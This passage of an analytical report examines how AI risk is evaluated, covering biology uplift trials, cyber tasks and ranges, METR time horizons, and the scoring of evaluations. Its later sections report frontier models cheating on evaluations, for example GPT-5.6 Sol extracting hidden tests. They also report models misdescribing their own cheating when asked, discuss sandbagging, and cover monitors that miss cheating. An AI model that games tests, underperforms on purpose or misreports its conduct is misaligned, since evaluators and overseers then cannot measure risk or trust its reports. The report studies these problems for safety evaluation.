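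AISI has contrary evidence from internal studies, in which novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship in cell culture, the only task where enough people succeeded to look for one. AISI's trends report gives no success rate for a comparison group in the internal studies, and the people who used the model most may have been the most determined. The published trial is therefore the stronger evidence on novices, but AISI's results are a reason not to treat it as final.

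### What the trial leaves open about later models

The trial does not show how much a 2026 model would help. GPT-5.5 scores about eight points higher than o3 on the virology test, but the trial provides no way to convert points on a question set into success in the lab. Hong and colleagues point out that biology-specific systems released since the trial make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols, the kind of work on which the trial's participants got bad advice. People are also getting more practised at using AI. Both changes would tend to raise uplift, but by an unknown amount.

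The trial also does not cover every kind of attacker. A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because the participants had a working laboratory, did the tasks separately, and did not have to buy equipment or avoid suspicion. But they had 156 hours and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, limits that a determined group would not face. Righetti says nobody yet knows whether trials of this kind overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against using theirs as an estimate of the worst case.

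Righetti also stresses that the trial directly addresses one threat model, a novice attempting work they could not otherwise do. An AI model might instead help a team of trained scientists design something new. Testing that would require recruiting experts, who are harder to find than undergraduates. It would also require defining success on a problem with no established answer. In its conversations with GPT-5.5, SecureBio saw more potential for the model to help experts plan than to help novices.

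Despite these limits, the trial changed how people judged the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after respondents saw the results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift. A fivefold uplift is well outside the interval for a typical task with mid-2025 models.

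### Short cyber tasks graded by human skill

Cyber evaluators can often do without human participants, because the model can carry out the attack itself and the target is only software. In each of AISI's short tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Of the 70 it uses to compare models over time, 18 are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 are for apprentices with roughly one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten.

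With this grading, the scores show what level of specialist a model could replace on a single problem. In late 2023, models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

While models failed at the apprentice level, the tasks gave a quick and fairly convincing reason to think that none could run a serious attack alone. That reason no longer holds, and the suite is also close to saturation, meaning that it has too few unsolved tasks left to tell strong models apart. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which uses the suite to track the rate of progress, reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 completed five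 of the six every time, and also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

A high score also needs checking, since AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Even if a model passes every task without cheating, the tasks leave out a large part of a real attack, in which an intruder has to link dozens of steps across several machines, remember what worked, and recover from mistakes. The private evaluation company Irregular built its benchmark, *CyScenarioBench*, around full scenarios because it found that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or fix their own errors.

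Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk from real operations. Its observation seems to support the opposite conclusion, since a model that can do every task but can't combine them is less dangerous than its scores suggest. Underestimation becomes a concern when models learn to combine tasks, because single-task tests would not detect the change. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says that models can now chain single tasks into full operations.

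### "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack

AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test whole operations. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so evaluators can record how far a model got even when it didn't finish. AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens in one attempt, forty times the usual limit on a short task.

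Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Scores were still rising as models approached the token limit, so AISI expects a higher limit to improve them further.

The range and the short tasks can rank models differently. AISI ran both on GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. A security team using these gaps to estimate how soon freely available models will match today's best would get nearly twice as long an estimate from the range. AISI puts less weight on the range result because it has many short tasks and very few ranges.

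According to AISI, a stalled attempt also does not show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

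A completed attack is more informative, within limits. AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview results that the model, once given network access, could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself. Attacks on the range start with that access, so they do not test how a model would get in. AISI says its ranges also "lack security features that are often present, such as active defenders and defensive tooling". The ranges do not penalise actions that would set off an alarm in a real company, so an attack that a real security team would stop within minutes can still succeed. AISI says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

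AISI has said it will build ranges with monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for active defenders, and warns that ranges without them may soon be saturated too. RAND's researchers saw one AI model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved it time and money. Evaluators would miss this if they reset the network before each attempt.

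### When to move to a costlier test

Evaluators in both fields have in effect followed the same rule. They use a cheap test while a low score on it can still rule out the risk, and pay for a more realistic one when it no longer can. Righetti describes how, until recently, companies could cite models' below-expert scores on biology question sets as part of the case that the risk was low. Once models outscored the experts, the question sets could no longer support that case, and evaluators had to find out what novices could actually do with a model's help. Short cyber tasks stopped providing reassurance in much the same way, and the same is now happening with undefended cyber ranges.

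The rule saves money, but it can produce results too late. If researchers start designing a trial only after the cheap test has stopped working, they may need more than a year to get an answer, and companies release new models every few months. Four frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR's Righetti thinks the trial should have happened earlier. He proposes running such trials regularly, perhaps twice a year, and using their results to interpret the question sets that evaluators run on each model in between. He adds that this is acceptable only where a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, and a developer can't take back model weights it has already published.

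Righetti also disputes that question sets are much cheaper than trials. By his figures, LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million, a million more than the trial. Question sets are cheap to rerun on a new model, but if they are mainly useful for showing that models fall short of experts, they often stay useful for only months. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, and adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. In his experience, people who can run a trial well are scarcer than money.

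Irregular would keep the cheap single-task tests even after models pass them, and add harder ones alongside the long scenarios. This seems right, at least for cyber. When a model stalls halfway through a cyber range, a difficult task that isolates the relevant skill can help show why.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to wait for laboratory trials before acting. SecureBio, relying only on its question set, recommended that public models should not give expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm. Hong and colleagues found that question sets may overstate the help novices get, and they want policy to rest on repeated tests in physical laboratories. Righetti agrees that such trials are needed but doesn't want developers to wait for them. He says the filters that block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that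 starts work on them only after a trial finds a large effect will be too late.

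## Building a general measure of autonomous work

Evaluators build biology and cyber tests around particular harms. METR's two precursors to AI takeover, automated AI research and rogue replication, draw on a much broader mix of skills, so METR wanted a general measure of how well a model works on its own. It also wanted the measure to stay useful as models improved. The tasks in an ordinary benchmark tend to be of similar difficulty, so models soon saturate it and researchers move to a harder one, whose scores they can't compare with the earlier ones.

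*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out METR's solution of rating every task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

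### The three task suites

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three suites.

| Suite | Tasks | Time a skilled person takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write the program (56 minutes) |
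| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a language model after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the numbers that represent words |

RE-Bench is also the source of the task described earlier, in which an agent must build a language model without division or exponentiation. METR wrote SWAA to measure older models. HCAST's easiest tasks take a person about a minute, and GPT-3 failed all of them, so the two longer suites could not distinguish GPT-3 from anything weaker. Early models could pass some of SWAA's one-step questions, which extended the record back to 2019.

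Each task comes with instructions, any files it needs, and a program that scores the result. It also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers what they already tried.

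David Rein, one of the paper's authors, gave three reasons for METR's focus on software in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The threats that worry METR most depend on skill in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. Developers put much of their effort into these fields, and a program can check the answers. Rein accepted that this choice makes models look more capable than they are at other work.

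### Timing the people

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They had about five years of experience on average and worked in the same computing environment as the models. Kwa and colleagues used 558 of their attempts, 286 of which succeeded. METR staff did the SWAA tasks in a web application that could time answers of a second or two.

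For each HCAST task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean stops people who take far longer than others from dominating the estimate. It also predicted the models' results better than the ordinary average did.

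RE-Bench tasks have no natural finishing point. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR rates every task at eight hours. A model passes if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. Researchers estimated how long 21 HCAST tasks take people because METR had no usable human times for them.

Rein told AXRP that failures are difficult to interpret, which is why METR discards them even though a task that half the professionals fail is presumably hard. Some people had never used a tool that the task required. Others got bored, or gave up early because METR paid bonuses for success and they could earn more on an easier task. A success at least shows that someone can do the task in that time.

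### Why human time

Researchers usually call one model smarter than another if it can solve problems that fewer people can solve. By that standard, models were already doing very well in 2025, when they could answer International Mathematical Olympiad questions, but they still failed at errands only a little harder than booking a flight. Rein told AXRP that METR wanted a scale that would capture this weakness. If everyone timed on a task already has the relevant expertise, their time depends less on rare knowledge and more on the number of steps in the task.

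Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, objected that measuring tasks by how long they take people may give similar scores to tasks of very different difficulty. For example, multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation, for people who know how. Rein thought other benchmarks already covered that kind of difficulty, but acknowledged that METR had not tried every alternative scale.

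The main argument for human time is that it predicts success rates fairly well on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. The tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which makes a strong correlation easier to get, so human time may not distinguish a two-hour task from a three-hour one very well.

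One small experiment shows how the scale can fail. METR took a task in which people and models had to find a fact in a folder of documents, and replaced the folder and file names with meaningless ones. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50% of attempts instead of 34%. The original question had mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more broadly.

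In other fields, the relationship can be too weak to use. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used video length as a rough substitute for human time on questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, a video would have to last more than 1,000 minutes before the model's success fell below half. METR thinks the number of steps needed to answer a question hardly grows with video length, so it doesn't report a horizon for these tasks.

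### From attempts to a curve

For the 2025 paper, METR ran each model about eight times on each task, with a scaffold that let it write Python and use a command line. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and METR counts an attempt as a fail if it finds that the model cheated. It then fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

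Here *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. The slope, *b*, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^*b*.

METR chooses the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It reduces the weight of similar tasks so that a large family, such as crossword puzzles, doesn't determine the result. Each task from a family of *n* tasks counts for 1/√*n*. In a family of 16, each task counts for a quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

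GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the OpenAI model that METR assessed for takeover risk in November 2025, makes a convenient example. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, or 162 minutes, and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the odds of success are four to one, which gives:

*b* × log₂(162/30) = ln 4

The logarithm on the left is about 2.43, and ln 4 is about 1.39, so *b* is about 0.57. This is close to 0.6, the average slope across the models in METR's original suite. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

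These two numbers determine the predicted chance of success for a task of any length. A 16-hour task is 960 minutes, about 2.57 doublings beyond the horizon, so its predicted chance is 1 / (1 + exp(0.57 × 2.57)), or about 19%. The same calculation gives about 69% for a one-hour task and 29% for an eight-hour one.

The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the model may pass some of them every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

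### Why the ends of the curve deserve less trust

The 19% figure for a 16-hour task depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Since the 80% point for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 5.4 times shorter than the horizon, the 20% point has to be 5.4 times longer, at about 14.6 hours, even if the model did better or worse than that on very long tasks. The suite METR used for this model had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so the data could do little to correct the assumption.

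Results on very long tasks can also change the fitted curve for short ones. If a new model does better on very long tasks and no worse on short ones, the curve may become flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the model hasn't become less reliable at anything.

Failures on easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect on the fitted curve. With the values above, the curve gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about one chance in 600 of failing a task that takes a person four seconds. If a model does fail such a task, perhaps through a formatting slip, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter, because a flatter curve makes that failure less improbable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results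 were strictly better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also tried giving every model the same slope. This predicted results on unseen task families better than any other method it tested, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

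The problem is worse at the high success rates that matter for some threats. A rogue model that has to avoid detection must fail less often than one step in five. The formula puts the 99% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about 36 seconds, but this number means very little. In a list of the method's limitations that METR published in January 2026, one of the paper's main authors estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could contain errors, because no model could reach 99% if 2% of them were broken.

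### The seven-month doubling

The paper became well known for a trend Kwa and colleagues found across 12 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds, while OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons showed them doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Horizons seemed to grow faster among models released in 2024 and 2025, but there were too few of these models to be sure.

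METR trusts this slope more than any single horizon estimate, because most of the errors affect all models alike. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model that can attempt them scores higher, and the line moves up without getting steeper.

The slope of the trend also matters more to a forecast than the current horizon does. At the trend rate, horizons would take about 4.8 years to grow from o1's 39 minutes to 167 hours, a month of human work. That date would be only 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

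### How precise a single horizon is

METR calculates its error bars by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts thousands of times, and refits the curve each time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this gives a 95% interval of 75 to 350 minutes. Error bars have normally been about a factor of two in each direction, according to the January list, and they have widened as models approach the top of the suite. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

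Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all the models attempt the same tasks. Even so, according to METR's list, it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The choice of tasks causes most of this uncertainty. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that difference came from excluding its high scores on a few RE-Bench tasks. METR considers those scores legitimate. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons between one and four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Since METR also publishes the topics of these tasks, a developer could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without intending to.

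Mistakes in the analysis can also affect the estimates. METR found in early 2026 that a term in its fitting procedure had made all the curves slightly too flat. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. That change is well within the error bars but larger than some of the gaps people notice between models.

### Other kinds of work

A horizon on METR's suite doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. When METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, it found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics contests and programming. For tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the same gap applied to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its horizon for such work would be between 1.5 and 4 minutes.

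Poor perception probably explains much of this. On one of the benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its creators examined. These results date from 2025, and METR found that horizons for computer use were roughly two years behind those for software and growing about as fast. But the gap is directly relevant to rogue replication, since a model may have to use websites made for people to open accounts or rent servers.

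Models also do worse on messy tasks, even within software. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work harder than a test, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or the lack of any way to check an answer. With each additional feature, success rates fell about eight percentage points further below what a task's length would predict. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than eight. The researchers thought writing a good research paper would involve between nine and 15.

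The suite contains nothing as messy as real research, and METR wants to know whether AI can automate that research. Among tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points on both the messier and the tidier half between January 2023 and May 2025. This similar improvement gives some reassurance about the measure. But even the messier half was fairly tidy, so it is weak evidence about how fast models are improving at work outside the suite.

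### Whose time, and how long

According to the January list, different conventions for measuring how long tasks take humans could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. Switching from the geometric mean to an ordinary average would increase the average task's estimated time by about 25%. Counting a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours would increase it further, while hiring top engineers from AI companies would reduce it.

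Familiarity with the work makes a much bigger difference. METR gave its contractors a few problems from one of its own software projects and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One problem took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

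METR also estimated the time horizon of its human testers at about an hour and a half, although it paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues think this estimate is too low because so many people gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't show that a model has overtaken the professionals.

METR often has no measured human completion times for its longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger suite, reports that only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, while the other 26 relied on estimates. METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both and found that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 16 hours could take four.

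Errors this large probably make the strongest models' horizons too high, because METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks it rated longest. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added artificial errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggested that correcting for the errors would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

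### An outside criticism of the human times

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the human times are too poor to draw meaningful conclusions from the results. He estimates that METR had about three successful timings per task. The people timed came mainly from the professional networks of METR's staff and were paid $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Witkin doubts that the bonuses for speed made up for this. He adds that METR calculated its error bars as if the human times were exact.

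METR did not comment on these arguments before the article appeared, but the January list contains replies to much of their substance. Its author concedes that METR has few timings for each task, and explains that tasks and human timings are so expensive that METR did only the work needed for a sufficiently robust result. Adding random errors to the times had little effect on the trend. The author argues that errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much either, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

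Witkin is right that METR's error bars leave out errors in task length. METR confirmed this in March 2026, and found that a single person's time is often wrong by a factor of two or three. His best argument, though, is that the errors may be larger for long tasks. An expert can't answer a three-second question much faster than anyone else, but might finish a supposedly eight-hour task in one hour. If so, METR has overestimated the length of its longest tasks and made progress look too fast.

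Between GPT-2 and o3, the measured horizon grew by a factor of about 3,300, or 11.7 doublings. If METR had overstated o3's horizon tenfold and got GPT-2's exactly right, the true growth would be a factor of about 330, or 8.4 doublings, and the doubling time would rise from about seven months to roughly nine and a half. Correcting even a large error of the kind Witkin describes would therefore lengthen the doubling time noticeably, but horizons would still have grown exponentially and very fast over the six years.

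Measurement errors distort shorter trends much more. If horizons appear to double three times in a year, overstating the final horizon by a factor of two accounts for one of those doublings. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the January list's author, has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, which depends on long tasks, most of which METR hasn't timed.

Another possible defence is that METR's comparison across fields found exponential growth in software, science questions and computer use alike. Witkin reasonably replied in a comment at Transformer that those benchmarks share the same faults, including unrealistic tasks and guesses about how long the tasks take humans. Tesla's self-driving software was the one series in METR's comparison that did not come from a benchmark, and its horizon doubled only about every 20 months. Evidence from one company's cars isn't enough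 to settle the matter, but it suggests that progress outside benchmarks may be slower.

### What METR's measure can support

METR's January list still endorses the slope of the long-run trend and the use of human times to turn benchmark scores into an intuitive comparison between models and people. These claims seem right for self-contained software and research tasks. A horizon also gives a rough idea of a single model's level, though differences smaller than about a factor of two are unreliable. Horizons of several months would be hard even to define, because most projects that long involve working with other people, and METR has no tasks in which a model does that.

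A long horizon is much better evidence that a model could speed up AI research than that it could survive on its own. HCAST and RE-Bench test the kind of engineering a model would have to do to automate AI research, but little of the judgement about what to work on. Rogue replication would also require a model to get past people trying to stop it, yet none of METR's original tasks involves other autonomous agents, and very few penalise a single mistake. A model that fails at tidy software tasks is unlikely to manage complicated operations under those conditions, so a short horizon is some evidence against both of METR's precursors.

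## Running the test so that the score means something

A short time horizon is evidence against a precursor only if the model failed because it couldn't do the work. Models also fail because a tool breaks, because they run out of time, or because a task has no solution. Evaluators need to check successes too, since a model can score full marks by finding the answer key. Sorting out these cases takes evaluators much longer than the runs take.

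### METR's procedure

METR explains on its time horizon page that its staff begin by connecting to a new model and learning how it behaves. For an unreleased model, they also have to set up access controls and work around quirks in an unfamiliar interface. For a model with public weights, they need a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no copies of METR's private tasks.

They then try the model on a small development set of tasks and choose a scaffold, which may be general-purpose, such as ReAct, or one of the developers' own products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. They also fix spurious failures, which come from the set-up rather than a lack of ability, such as when a model writes a correct command in a format the scaffold can't read.

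Staff adjust the scaffold on one set of tasks and score the model on a separate, larger set. If they used the same tasks for both, they might fit the scaffold to those tasks, and the score would overstate how well the model does on new ones.

METR runs the model six times on each task in the test set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Each run starts afresh and continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens. Six attempts per task are enough for an average over the whole suite, but too few to tell much about any single task. A model that solves a task one time in five would fail all six attempts about 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

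The runs should take about a day, but staff have to restart some of them when the software that manages the runs breaks or they find a faulty task. Staff then check whether the model had enough tokens and look for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and settle the final scores. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

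That is a long time for an outside evaluator with access to an unreleased model. SecureBio, for example, had one week with GPT-5.5. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, warns that pressure to keep up with faster releases may leave evaluators too little time for the checks needed for a high-confidence result.

### Why a score can be too low

Weak elicitation is the most familiar cause. In early guidance for evaluators, METR's *Resources* describes a level of effort that a small, experienced team could manage within a month. The team looks for failures that a developer could easily fix and corrects them during the test. This requires judgement, because the score will be too low if evaluators overlook a weakness that is easy to fix and too high if they excuse a real weakness as spurious.

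Even a careful team may get much less out of a model than is possible. METR thought that people with access to a model's weights, or more freedom to train it further, could probably improve an agent much more than METR had. A developer has both, as does anyone who steals the weights.

The score also depends on how much computing power the model can use. Some models in AISI's cyber tests were still improving as they approached the token limit. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving. AISI cautioned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). One remedy is to report more than one result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots performance against the amount of reasoning the model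 does, so readers can see whether the score was still rising.

Broken tasks also lower scores. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, which made it impossible to solve. If evaluators don't notice a mistake like this, they record a failure that has nothing to do with the model's capability.

The hardest cause of a low score to rule out is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Better tools and more tokens don't help if the model isn't trying, and a deliberate mistake can look just like an unintended one. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging. It tested them in an auditing game, where investigators try to find a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered whether the model was sandbagging, since a low score would then have meant little.

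When the conclusion is that a risk is low, underestimating a model's capability is the more dangerous error, because a company may release the model or relax its precautions as a result. An overestimate may lead to costly and unnecessary precautions, but further testing can correct the mistake before anyone gets hurt.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task sets a lower bound on a system's ability. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because better elicitation might turn it into a pass. An evaluator who wants to conclude that a risk is low therefore has to show that people tried hard to get the model to succeed. The lower bound holds only if the model passed by actually doing the task.

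### Why a score can be too high

A model may have seen a task, or its solution, during training. METR wrote most of its early tasks from scratch for this reason, and it still keeps some private. An agent can also come across an answer during the test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used a language model to search its old test records for cheating. CAISI found cases of "solution contamination", in which an agent got hold of information that gave away the answer, and of "grader gaming", in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring. People then confirmed each successful case that CAISI reported.

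AISI used a similar method to estimate how often models try to cheat in its cyber tests. The tasks require hacking a defined target within stated rules, and AISI counted any step outside those limits as cheating. All five models it tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats such rates as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some attempts.

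More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones. AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large influence on how often it cheats, so evaluators can't use a model's general ability to predict how much cheating to expect.

Asking a model about its conduct is not a reliable check either. When AISI did this, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they admitted the action but claimed the rules allowed it, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was only a partial guide, because it often didn't mention the cheating, but in some cases it showed a model considering whether an action would be cheating and then going ahead.

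AISI therefore has people read the records of its tests before it publishes a capability result. To the best of its knowledge, no model has raised a published score by cheating without AISI noticing. This is reassuring about crude cheating, but AISI can't tell how much cheating its reviewers miss.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, reviewers detected cheating but had no satisfactory way to score it. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR believes the wording of the scaffold's prompts and the task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so different wording might have produced a different rate.

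METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon under three scoring rules. The table shows the results, along with how each rule would score an invented case. In that case, a model attempts a task six times, solving it honestly twice, failing honestly once and cheating three times.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Score in the invented case | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
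| Count them as failures | 2 of 6 (33%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 2 of 3 (67%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | 5 of 6 (83%) | Over 270 hours | Estimate far outside the suite's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. The model didn't do the task, so the run provides no evidence that it could have, and using the same rule for every model keeps the results comparable. But a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly because cheating was easier. The rule then understates the model's capability, which could lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that the risk is low.

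Discarding the runs avoids this assumption. When a model cheats, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have done the task honestly, and can reasonably treat the result as missing. This works well if the cheating is random, but if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the discarded runs are ones it would have failed, and the remaining runs make it look too strong. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work.

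Counting cheating as success can overstate a model's ability, because a flaw in the test may be much easier to find than the solution. If a task takes a person 20 hours and a model finds a shortcut that would take a person ten minutes, its pass isn't evidence that it can do 20 hours of work. Counting cheating also produces an estimate far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements from its suite unreliable. The argument for counting it is that a criminal using the model wouldn't care whether it followed the rules, and that finding a flaw in a test takes some of the same skill as finding one in a real system.

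The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of roughly 4.6 doublings. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, models would take more than two and a half years to improve that much. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, including the one from its standard method. This seems right, because each interval is calculated under a single scoring rule and leaves out the uncertainty about which rule to use.

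METR still had to reach a conclusion, so it relied on other evidence: the model's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had placed the model below "High", a less demanding threshold.

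This evidence is weaker than a sound measurement would have been. The benchmark scores came from the company under assessment, and a long-term trend is a poor guide to a model that departs from it. The evidence still reasonably supports METR's conclusion, because full automation of AI research would be a large jump that would probably have shown up in other results. It would not be enough to decide whether a model was just above or below a nearer threshold.

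### When a model recognises the test

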